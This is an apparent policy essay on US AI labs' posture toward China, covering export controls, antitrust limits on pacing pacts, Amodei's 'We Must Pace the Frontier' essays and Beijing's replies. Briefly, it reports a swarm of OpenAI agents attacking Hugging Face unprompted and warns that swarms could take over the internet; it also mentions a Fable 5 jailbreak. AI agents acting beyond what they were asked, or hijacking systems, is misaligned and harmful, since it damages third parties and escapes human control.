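# Should AI Labs Take a Conciliatory Posture Toward China?

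## What an AI lab can decide about China

Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, are mostly American or Chinese. The American labs include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. Their Chinese rivals, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, are some months behind by most estimates. The US and Chinese governments both expect AI to matter for military and economic power, so the American labs have to decide how to speak about China, what to ask of Washington, and whether to work with Chinese researchers and firms.

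Some people want the labs to help bring about a settlement between the US and China, because they think a hostile race makes disaster more likely for everyone. Others call this naive, arguing that Beijing may refuse to negotiate seriously or may sign an agreement and then cheat, and that the labs should prepare for that. Most of the most vocal participants in this debate have a stake in the answer. Anthropic and OpenAI compete with Chinese models for customers, Nvidia would make money selling China the chips that US rules block, and each government wants an advantage over the other.

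### Engagement, accommodation and denial

A lab's posture toward China consists of what it says, lobbies for, sells, shares and refuses. "Cooperating with China" is too vague to describe a posture, because it covers acts with very different drawbacks.

Engagement means talks and exchanges with Chinese counterparts, and it need not involve concessions. For example, American and Chinese researchers might meet to compare how they test whether models would help with biological weapons. Accommodation means giving up an advantage or demand to reach a settlement both sides can accept. For example, a lab might offer to drop its support for a chip restriction if Chinese labs opened their training runs to inspection. Denial means keeping chips, chipmaking tools or models out of Chinese hands to slow Chinese AI, as when a lab asks Congress to close a loophole in the chip rules. A conciliatory posture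 favours engagement, avoids hostile language and is open to accommodation. A lab would be taking this posture if it sent staff to the talks, stopped calling China an enemy and made it known that its position on chips was negotiable.

A lab can support safety talks and chip controls at once. Axios's *The 3 big conflicts in AI race against China* reports that, during the week of President Trump's Beijing summit in May 2026, OpenAI's Chris Lehane floated a global system of AI governance that might include China, while Anthropic published a post in favour of stricter export controls, the government limits on selling chips, chipmaking tools or technology abroad. But in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", whose last step is coordination with non-democratic governments under international inspection, according to the law firm Holland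 & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. On Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's reasoning, denying China technology is what brings it to negotiate. He told CNBC during the summit that the two countries would set up a protocol on AI safety, and that this was possible only because the United States was ahead.

### The choices that belong to a lab

Public language is the easiest thing for a lab to change. A conciliatory lab talks about dangers both countries face, such as terrorists with AI-designed pathogens, and limits its criticism to particular acts. A hostile one describes AI as an arms race that democracies must win against the Chinese Communist Party. In the Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026), the China specialist Kyle Chan and the former White House official R. David Edelman both rejected "race" as a description. Edelman thought Americans use the word largely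 to justify policies after the fact, though he found racing more deeply built into China's politics. The host, Ryan Hass, observed that the Trump administration invokes the race to explain why it limits regulation of AI companies, which gives those companies a commercial reason to like the word.

A hostile lab lobbies for tighter export controls on chips and chipmaking tools and for penalties on Chinese firms. A conciliatory lab might ask Washington to loosen the controls or, more modestly, accept them for now and argue that the government should be willing to trade some of them away. In either case, the lab can only try to influence the policy, which officials and Congress decide.

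A lab decides, within the law, who may buy its models. It can refuse every customer under Chinese ownership, or it can sell ordinary models to Chinese firms and hold back only the dangerous ones. A more conciliatory lab could also give Chinese network defenders limited access to a dangerous model so that they can patch their own systems. Anthropic faced a similar choice in April 2026 with Mythos, a model unusually good at finding software flaws. It withheld Mythos from the public and gave a small group access for defensive work. Chinese officials asked for access and did not get it, according to a contributor to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?*. The same contributor noted that the EU's cyber agency also had to wait for an invitation, so the refusal is weak evidence of hostility specifically toward China.

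A lab can also decide whether to take part in joint research and Track 2 dialogue (unofficial talks between experts or companies, without governments as parties). A conciliatory lab sends senior engineers and lets them write papers with Chinese colleagues on how to test models, while a hostile one keeps its staff at home and treats every contact as a leak. The 2024 AI talks between the US and Chinese governments in Geneva give some reason to think engineers would be useful. Foreign Ministry officials, rather than technical experts, led the Chinese delegation, and a ChinaFile contributor judged that the talks produced no meaningful progress.

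Labs can also share incident reports and safety methods. If an AI agent breaks out of a test environment, its developer can tell Chinese rivals how it happened, on the same terms as American ones. Or it can share only with other American labs, and work with them to counter Chinese companies. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) describes how the three companies pool information through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, to detect unauthorized distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another. Full openness also carries a risk, since a detailed account of how a safeguard failed can help somebody defeat the next one.

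The most consequential choice is a pledge to slow down. Anthropic has said it expects it would slow or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Such a pledge is conciliatory if it counts Chinese labs' restraint and they could realistically meet its terms. It becomes hostile when American labs slow down together behind controls meant to hold China further back, and Chinese state media read Amodei's September essay that way. Tom's Hardware reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* that the essay stated a wish to slow China's progress and widen the American lead. *China Daily* called the proposal a "club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced."

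### What only governments can do

No company can sign a treaty, grant a licence to export chips, or send inspectors into a Chinese data centre. A company also cannot run the most important kind of incident channel, on which one government tells another that a runaway AI system, and not its army, is attacking a power grid, because the person answering must be able to hold back a military response. For the same reason, the 2024 statement on keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons came from Presidents Biden and Xi, and the US-China talks on advanced AI agreed in September 2026 (the SI Dialogue) are between states.

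Many people inside the labs accept this limit. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta and other labs signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development, should that become necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). A lab acting alone can make itself easier to check. Anthropic has committed to giving outside evaluators employee-like access to its systems without waiting for its rivals. A later agreement would need evaluators who know how to do this work.

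### Export rules and the order of June 2026

US export law covers information as well as goods. Under the Export Administration Regulations, a company may need a licence to share "technology", roughly the information required to develop, produce or use a controlled product. Giving such information to a foreign person can count as an export even inside the United States, known as a deemed export. A lab in the United States that shows a visiting Chinese scientist the unpublished details of a controlled system may therefore be exporting them.

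Using a model over the internet was not previously treated as an export. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department's export bureau said that remote access to cloud software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A January 2025 rule extended controls to model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, but the Trump administration chose not to enforce it.

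On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could have access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said it could not separate foreigners from Americans at short notice, and it switched both models off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern. It understood that officials had heard of a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and it maintained that the flaws found by that method were minor and that other public models could find them too. Anthropic had a commercial interest in defending its product. Amazon and other firms had warned the department that the models were open to misuse, according to Engadget's *US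 government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026).

Two weeks later Commerce exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, and about 100 organisations regained access to the model. On 30 June, 18 days after imposing the requirement, Commerce dropped it for both models. Engadget, citing the *Financial Times*, reported that Anthropic had by then agreed to detect and address security risks in advance.

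One of the two legal grounds for the order was the risk of diversion to military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Commerce nonetheless applied it to every foreigner, including Canadians, and Mayer Brown found no precedent for that. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. Whatever the courts decide, a lab that wants to give Chinese defenders access to a strong model now knows that the government may block that access within a day, and may cut off the lab's other customers too.

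Some technologists also blamed the order on Anthropic's public warnings about AI. Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026) reported a *Financial Times* count in which about 5 of every 1,000 words from Anthropic that year concerned risk, regulation or restrictions, compared with 0.6 for OpenAI. The count cannot show that these warnings caused the order, and according to the reports, the jailbreak was a more immediate trigger.

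### Antitrust law and promises to slow down

An agreement among labs to slow down would be subject to Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the US ban on agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds, such as agreements to limit output, as illegal per se, without hearing the justification. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) argues that a coordinated pause has the form of an agreement to limit output, since competitors would be agreeing not to develop and release products.

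A lab that pauses alone is legally safe, because there is no agreement to challenge in court. But it also achieves little, and Anthropic has said that a unilateral pause would mainly change who is in front. Felstead analyzes a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer pauses when its model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other labs with similar models then pause too, until the danger is dealt with. The legal risk is low if each lab decides for itself, higher if each signs a contract with a shared auditor, and highest under a formal pact. The commitments, duties to notify, checks and penalties that make a pause hold are also what a plaintiff would use to prove an agreement.

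Safety may not work as a defence either. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public. Felstead acknowledges that judges might be more lenient with AI labs, because the risks are catastrophic and fall on people outside any transaction. But a company lawyer still has to consider the risk of years of litigation and triple damages.

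On 18 September 2026, four paying subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google (Los Angeles Times, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). They allege that the companies' leaders formed an illegal pact largely through public statements on 12 September, when Amodei published his essay and the others replied in agreement. The plaintiffs still have to prove that an exchange of essays and posts amounts to an agreement. Amodei had asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for some safety conversations, and OpenAI's Sam Altman answered that the work could begin without one.

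Officials have shown little support for an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek one while also lobbying for regulation, though he was giving his personal opinion, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, was milder and offered to meet with any frontier lab that had a concrete concern. Under a 2014 policy statement, companies can share technical data on cyber threats with little antitrust risk, but the statement does not settle whether they can agree on the pace of development or the timing of releases, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Most of the antitrust experts polled for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust*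 (2026) also opposed an exemption but saw value in guidance from the agencies.

A lab can share incident reports with some confidence, at least where export rules allow it, but it cannot safely agree with other labs on how fast to develop AI. Felstead's cleanest remedy is a statute that orders developers to stop at defined thresholds, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy. Beijing would probably value a joint promise to slow down more than anything else the American labs could offer, but that is also what they are least able to deliver without the US government.

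### The security dilemma

A security dilemma arises when steps one state takes to defend itself look like threats to another, which then arms in turn. This can happen even if neither wants a fight, because each can see what the other is building but not why, and so prepares for the worst. After several rounds, both have spent a great deal and are less safe than when they began.

Defensive uses of AI can easily prompt a rival to build offensive tools, because a model that finds software flaws so that their owners can fix them will also find flaws for an attacker. Anthropic offered Mythos for defence, but a ChinaFile contributor reports that the news raised worries in China about the country's cyber defences and created a new urgency to build comparable offensive tools. Chip controls may work in a similar way. Chan told Brookings that they slow Chinese labs in the near term by limiting the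 computing power available to train and run models, but push Beijing to develop its own chip industry over a longer period. An American official can then take that industry as proof that the controls were needed.

The labs' own rivalry is often described as a prisoner's dilemma, as in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In that game, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, even though both would gain from cooperating. Friendly words do not change that incentive, so the players need enforcement. In a security dilemma, by contrast, each side would hold back if it could be sure the other would too, so reassurance is valuable. If Beijing wants dominance regardless of what Americans do, reassurance only hurts the side that offers it.

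### What the decision turns on

How far a lab should go depends first on how much racing raises the chance that somebody loses control of an AI system. The greater this added danger, the more restraint a modest chance of slowing both countries can justify.

The next question is whether Beijing would reciprocate, which means both negotiating in earnest and keeping to what it signs.

An AI lab's options for conciliation vary widely in what the lab would lose if conciliation fails. It can withdraw a softer speech within a day or walk out of a dialogue, but it cannot take back a technical method it has handed over. If it pauses development while a rival trains its next model, the lost months may be just as hard to recover.

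## What labs have done so far and how Beijing answered

Most of the evidence on how Beijing reacts to a lab's posture comes from Anthropic, which has refused Chinese-owned customers, accused Chinese labs of copying its models and lobbied for tighter chip controls. In September 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed slowing AI development and eventually cooperating with China to do so, but he also asked Washington to keep advanced chips out of Chinese hands. Chinese officials and state media attacked the proposal within two days.

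### Anthropic's ban on Chinese-owned customers

Anthropic's terms of service already prohibited the use of its models in China, but Chinese firms kept getting access through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. In September 2025 the company extended the ban to any business with majority Chinese ownership, wherever it operates. It explained in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) that Chinese law can compel such firms to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that even those operating abroad would find it hard to refuse. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025) reports that Anthropic also worried that foreign subsidiaries could use its technology to further military applications.

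The ban applies based on who owns a customer, regardless of what the customer does. A furniture retailer in Singapore with a Chinese parent company loses access just as a Chinese AI developer does. This makes the rule simple to apply, but many of the businesses it cuts off may pose no military risk.

Anthropic's terms already excluded China before the ban, which added an ownership test. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) was therefore too broad in describing the ban as the first time a US AI company had limited sales to China. In Senate testimony that December, Chhabra (2025), speaking for Anthropic, said the company was still the only frontier lab to have adopted such a test.

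Anthropic's ban on China-controlled firms could affect revenues in the hundreds of millions, according to TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025). A company willing to risk that much revenue probably believes at least some of its security warnings. But the ban also keeps Anthropic's models away from competing Chinese developers, so outsiders can't tell exactly how much of the decision was due to principle rather than commercial interest.

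### The distillation accusations

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its models on an industrial scale. A lab distills a rival's model by training its own model on the rival's answers, and can gain some of the rival's abilities without paying for the research behind them. Distillation also weakens chip controls, because it lets a lab short of computing power make up part of the shortfall.

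Anthropic claimed that it could use account records to trace the queries to individual researchers at the Chinese labs, according to ChinaTalk's *China Reacts to Anthropic-DoW*. Outsiders cannot easily check this, because Anthropic holds the records. In September, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency backed the accusation in a joint advisory. The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* reported that the advisory described "aggressive, malicious" efforts by Chinese developers to extract capabilities from Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT. The agencies are well placed to know, but they belong to a government that is competing with China.

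China's Commerce Ministry called the American claims groundless and added that many AI companies use distillation. The fact that distillation is common does little to support the ministry's denial, because the Americans objected to labs copying a competitor's model against that company's wishes, which is quite different from a lab distilling its own large model into a smaller one.

The Chinese press treated the February accusations as a political attack. It repeatedly used the phrase "the thief crying thief", and columnists at the news site Guancha, among others, argued that Anthropic had trained its own models on internet data scraped without authorization. The technology outlet 36Kr found the timing suspicious. On the day of the post, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had summoned Anthropic to the Pentagon to demand that it remove Claude's safeguards for military use, and 36Kr argued that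 the company was invoking the Chinese threat to win a contract dispute.

The dates fit that theory, but Anthropic had been making similar arguments about China for months before the dispute peaked. If the company hoped its hawkish line on China would earn goodwill in Washington, it got little. Within days, Trump barred it from federal contracts, and Hegseth said he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label previously reserved for foreign adversaries such as Huawei.

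In July 2026 Anthropic again urged tighter export controls, saying that Chinese rivals were using distillation to close the gap rapidly, as Seth (2026) reported in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*. That same week Moonshot, one of the three labs Anthropic had accused, was in the news for its model Kimi K3. Zimmermann (2026) wrote in *New Chinese AI chatbot Kimi K3 rivals US leaders in the field* that Moonshot was quickly catching up with Anthropic and OpenAI. Distillation could explain this, but so could good engineering at Moonshot, and the model's quality alone does not show how much each contributed.

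### What each company stands to gain

Anthropic and OpenAI mostly sell online access to closed models. Chinese labs such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot compete with open-weight models, which a business can download, adapt and run on its own machines, often at lower cost. Anything that slows the Chinese labs therefore helps the American ones commercially, whether or not it improves security. Anthropic also sells no chips, so a ban on selling them to China costs it no revenue. Its customer ban did cost it some revenue, so that ban is better evidence of its sincerity than its support for chip controls.

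Some analysts think the safety warnings are commercial too. Mint's *America versus China* reports that the market research firm PitchBook called the labs' appeals "tactical market strategies". Dramatic accounts of what AI can do support high valuations, and audits and other rules could burden open-weight startups that cannot afford to comply. Anthropic has had public shareholders to satisfy since it listed on Nasdaq in November 2026. PitchBook's argument shows that the labs have a commercial motive, but a lab with that motive could still be right about the danger.

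Nvidia has the opposite interest, because China is a market for its chips. In December 2025 Trump announced that the company could export its H200 processors there, subject to a 25% fee on sales, and critics including Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of selling out national security (Fortune, 2026). Congress has since considered taking back some control. The AI OVERWATCH Act, as introduced in the House, would require the Commerce Department to notify Congress at least 30 days before approving certain chip exports, and Congress could block them by joint resolution. A House committee advanced the bill 42 to 2 in January 2026, according to *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026). If such bills passed, Nvidia would lose sales and Anthropic would gain from weaker competition.

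Leaders at OpenAI and Google have sometimes sounded more open to China than Anthropic's, though they face the same Chinese competitors. Lehane, for example, floated a global system of AI governance. eWeek's *Anthropic CEO* reported that at Davos in January 2026, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Amodei were both willing to slow down somewhat if Chinese firms would agree to it. Amodei was hardly conciliatory on that trip, since he also compared selling AI chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

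Meta's line on China has shifted with its needs. In 2016 Mark Zuckerberg jogged around Tiananmen Square, which Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* calls a publicity stunt to court the Chinese government. Two years later, facing the Senate over the Cambridge Analytica scandal, he warned that restricting American innovation in areas such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. Other firms have used the same argument to seek government business. Just after Trump's inauguration in 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling him that America "must win the AI war".

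Transformer acknowledges that some of these executives have legitimate concerns and believe what they say. But the argument has been useful to companies that wanted lighter regulation, defence contracts or export controls. Officials in Beijing and American readers therefore have reason to discount it.

### What Amodei proposed in September 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei argued that labs must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. One reason was that AI systems had begun to speed up the building of their own successors, which could outrun people's ability to understand and control them. The other was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet by hijacking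 computers on a huge scale.

Lab employees had already published a July statement on slowing AI development, titled "Pacing the frontier", and Amodei turned the idea into three steps. First, each lab would admit outside evaluators, which Anthropic committed to doing immediately. Second, labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible", taking into account how hard it is to check compliance. He added that the steps need not happen strictly in this order.

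Hassabis, Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman backed the proposal. Altman said pacing had been a main topic of discussion at OpenAI in recent weeks, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

In the passage on China, Amodei argued that labs in democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If they slow by more, the Chinese projects could pull ahead. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes his reasons for fearing this. Amodei expected the Chinese projects to run risks that American companies were carefully avoiding, such as building AI that does not do what its makers intend. He thought that even if those projects escaped such accidents, they could "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones.

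He therefore asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres in other countries. He also wanted better protection against the theft and distillation of American models. But he acknowledged that pacing AI globally "will require cooperation with China".

The size of the American lead explains why he wanted both. In January, Hassabis estimated that Chinese labs were about six months behind, and a Mozilla report cited by Mint found a gap of 4.4 months between the best closed American models and the best open-weight ones, many of them Chinese. Both figures are rough, and Mozilla's doesn't strictly compare two countries. But Amodei wrote that an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the risk. If American labs can slow down only while they stay ahead, a lead of about half a year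 doesn't give them that much time. Chip controls might lengthen the lead, and cooperation might get China to slow down too.

The controls make cooperation less attractive to Beijing. Amodei combined engagement with denial but offered no accommodation. He named nothing the United States would give up in return for Chinese restraint, and if his plan worked as described, China would still end up behind.

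Bauschard agrees that the US should keep pace with China, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead without demonstrating it. He asks which capabilities China would lead in, by how much and for how long. Building drones, for instance, takes more than a better model. It also takes factories, minerals, energy and trained engineers. He also points out that a very large American lead could give Beijing a reason to act against Taiwan or disrupt American AI before the lead became permanent.

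### How Beijing and Washington replied

The state-run *Global Times* answered the next day with an editorial calling the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI. The newspaper argued that the essay's real purpose was to hold back Chinese AI through technological barriers and shut China out of global governance. It did not dismiss the danger itself, and argued that excluding China would increase the "risks of loss of control", according to The Standard's *China state newspaper blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI*.

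Also that Sunday, Chen Yixin, who heads China's Ministry of State Security, published his own warning about AI. He wrote that "certain nations and organizations" could now find software vulnerabilities at scale and carry out complex hacking, which he called a serious risk to China's critical infrastructure. He also worried that "hostile forces" could use AI against the country's political and ideological security. His essay suggests that at least one senior Chinese official takes dangerous AI seriously, though he sees the danger largely as American AI in hostile hands.

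On Monday, when asked about Amodei's essay, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI, on which all parties should work together. The Commerce Ministry was harsher, but reports differ on what it was responding to. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that the ministry described the essay as further proof that the US was pursuing technological hegemony. The Korea Times connects the ministry's remarks to the previous week's distillation advisory.

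The *Global Times* also interviewed three Chinese researchers. Xiang Ligang, a commentator on telecoms and technology policy, said that Amodei accepted the need for China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead over it. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen, argued that once people describe AI as deciding national security and the future of civilisation, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure" rather than an ordinary business. If officials in Beijing share that view, they will treat a lab's chief executive almost as a spokesman for the American state, even when he disagrees with it.

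Amodei was in fact disagreeing with it. Four days before the essay appeared, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that the US could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause" (Center for American Progress, 2026). Trump said on the Sunday that "whoever wins AI wins", and on the Monday called efforts to slow AI a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States.

### Did the chip demands spoil the offer?

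The Chinese replies lend some support to the idea that Amodei's proposal failed because of his demands for containment. Guo, the *Global Times* and Xiang all objected to the confrontation or the restrictions, and none is on record as saying that slowing AI would be a mistake in itself. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute said Beijing would naturally ask, if Washington wants help with the safety of the most advanced AI while denying China the computing power to build it, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

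In a letter to the *Straits Times*, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, the freelance policy adviser Lorenzo Falcucci argued that Beijing was unlikely to negotiate after Amodei had called it authoritarian and a grave danger. He cited a study in which negative descriptions of an adversary made the public less willing to cooperate with it against common threats. He admitted that the study did not cover the leaders who would negotiate. Falcucci thought Amodei's case for export controls might be sound, but he advised talking first about what both countries stand to lose.

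Anthropic could have followed that advice without giving anything up, but doing so probably would not have changed much. Washington already restricted sales of the most advanced chips, and Amodei was largely asking it to maintain and tighten those restrictions. If he had left China out of the essay, the controls would still have been in force and Lee's question would still have had no answer. A lab can drop insulting language on its own, but only the US government can lift the controls behind the grievance.

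The alternative is that Beijing would have refused any slowdown, as Bessent asserted without offering evidence. Richard Hanania made a better argument in *Why Is China Not Freaking Out about AGI?*, pointing out that the Chinese state is quick to use force against things it considers harmful, even smoking and dancing in video games, yet was not trying to slow AI research. If its leaders feared losing control of AI as much as Amodei does, they would not need an American proposal to act. China also has the usual reason for a trailing country to refuse, since a slowdown might keep its labs behind just as they are catching up.

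Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, takes a position between the two. He expects China to reject any pacing deal that would keep it permanently in second place, but he thinks a mutual deal is possible if the US is prepared to apply pressure. The September replies fit this view well. Beijing was responding to a plan under which American labs would slow down only as far as they could without losing first place. It had grounds to reject that plan whether or not it would accept a better one.

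Another reason the episode is a poor test of Chinese intentions is that there was no deal to accept. Amodei runs a company and cannot bind the United States, and the president, who could, denounced the idea on the same day as the Chinese Foreign Ministry. If Guo had welcomed the essay, China would have publicly committed itself to a slowdown that Washington had already rejected. By criticising it, Beijing gave up nothing and could present itself as the side that favours cooperation.

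Beijing was still willing to talk despite its public criticism. Reuters' sources said that week that the two governments were planning to discuss the risks of frontier AI in mid-September. Another report denied that the discussion would take place, but later in the month the governments agreed to the SI Dialogue. An American lab would therefore have been wrong to take the *Global Times* editorial as ruling out talks. Neither the editorial nor the start of a dialogue shows whether China would agree to slow down.

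For a proper test, the US government would need to offer mutual restraint on terms that left China with something to gain. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposes a version of this in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). The US would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China it was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the Chinese leadership seemed determined to race regardless, the US would resume development as slowly as it could without losing to China. The pause would shrink the American lead, but Beijing would find it much harder to dismiss than an essay.

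### Anthropic's second essay

Amodei did not soften his position after the Chinese replies. On 30 November 2026 he published a second part, setting out principles for American legislation. He wanted companies to assess risks, test their models, admit independent auditors and wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to build its successor. He again asked for strong export controls, a block on China's remote access to data centres and a crackdown on distillation, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026). He also urged Congress to pass three bills on chips and chipmaking equipment, including the AI OVERWATCH Act.

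By then, Washington had moved partway toward Amodei's position. Since 19 November, a Commerce Department rule has required licences for certain shipments to overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. Beijing could see that the American government was adopting the restrictions in Amodei's September programme while its president rejected the rest, though the timing does not show that Anthropic's lobbying produced the rule.

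Cooperation with China was less prominent in the new essay. Lifland noted that Amodei mentioned international coordination sparingly and seemed to believe that a slowdown within the US could make the risks very small. Lifland disagrees because he thinks the slowdown must last many years, far longer than the American lead. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, is less worried about the lead than either of them, because he believes it is larger than Amodei suggests and leaves room for reasonable precautions. Beijing's consent matters far more if the lead is short, so the two critics would give a lab different advice.

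Amodei again rejected a full pause, partly because, he said, "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first" (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, 2026). But he announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security, and would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. If the American lead is four to six months, six weeks is roughly a quarter to a third of it.

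A conciliatory lab might offer Chinese labs a delay like this one, but Anthropic did not use it that way. The delay's length depended on Anthropic's own progress on security, not on anything a Chinese developer did. Anthropic had not promised Moonshot or DeepSeek anything if they postponed a training run in response. A delay that doesn't depend on what competitors do is safer under antitrust law, which is one reason American labs may keep making gestures that nobody in China has much reason to match.

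### Anthropic's reputation in China

ChinaTalk concluded in early 2026 that Beijing saw Anthropic as the most hawkish AI company, while Washington considered it too "woke" to trust. When Washington blacklisted Anthropic, Chinese social media users reacted mostly with irony because of the company's record on China, which ChinaTalk said included labelling China an enemy state in internal documents.

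The distillation post also gave Chinese commentators an argument against buying American AI. The Guancha columnists reasoned that if Anthropic could trace queries to individual researchers, then companies selling closed models were watching all their customers and might punish them in the name of security. ChinaTalk found this a little presumptuous, because firms that host open models can see similar data. But customers who download an open model and run it privately avoid this monitoring, and the best-known open models are Chinese, so the post gave Anthropic's rivals a selling point.

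A lab's reputation can also affect hiring. In his second essay, Amodei wrote that many recruits had joined Anthropic because of responsible practices it was known for, and that rivals became more interested in those practices after hearing this from candidates who had turned them down. If he is right, researchers care what a lab stands for, and those with family or colleagues in China may also consider what it says about the country.

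Some Chinese observers have read Anthropic more generously. Another Guancha column, Xinzhi Observatory, argued that Amodei's quarrels with the Chinese labs and with the Pentagon came from the same belief, that highly capable AI is dangerous in anyone's hands unless somebody constrains it. It granted that he had used the language of national security to join in America's competition with China. But it held that he was mainly motivated by concern about the spread of dangerous capabilities, not hostility to any one country, and said he "draws red lines in both directions". The column appeared in early 2026, before Amodei asked in September for an American lead that China would not be allowed to close.

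## The case for accommodation

Amodei's plan was to keep the United States ahead and seek China's cooperation from that position. People who favour accommodation think trying to stay ahead is a large part of the danger. They argue that racing makes developers cut back on safety, and that both countries would suffer if anyone lost control of an AI system. They also think the winner may gain less than it hopes and may frighten the loser into attacking, and that hostile language from the labs makes all of this more likely. Some of these claims have much better support than others, and some of the evidence also supports the case for a long American lead.

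### Why a race would make developers less careful

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is the best-known formal version of the argument. It models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended, so if the winner chose 0.7, the chance of disaster is 30%.

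How much safety the teams give up depends on their "enmity", or how much each minds losing to another. A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, and 0 if the winning AI causes a disaster, whoever built it. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 minus its enmity. At enmity 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at enmity 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose two teams are each equally likely to have any capability between 0 and 1, and neither knows its own capability or its rival's. If one team lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about 0.01, and the difference in value to it between winning and losing is its safety level times its enmity. But it would have won half the time anyway, and the chance that each of those wins ends in disaster also rises by 0.01. The gain and the loss balance when safety times enmity equals one half. At enmity 1, both teams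 therefore settle on a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. At enmity 0.5, neither team gains by cutting safety, so the chance of disaster is zero.

More generally, the safety level in this case is µ/(en), capped at 1, where e is enmity, n is the number of teams and µ is the top of the range of capabilities. When µ is high, skill matters much more than risk-taking, so a team gains little by cutting corners.

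The zero depends on the teams' ignorance. The formulas give these chances of disaster for the same two teams when they know more:

| What each team knows | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 56% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 42% |

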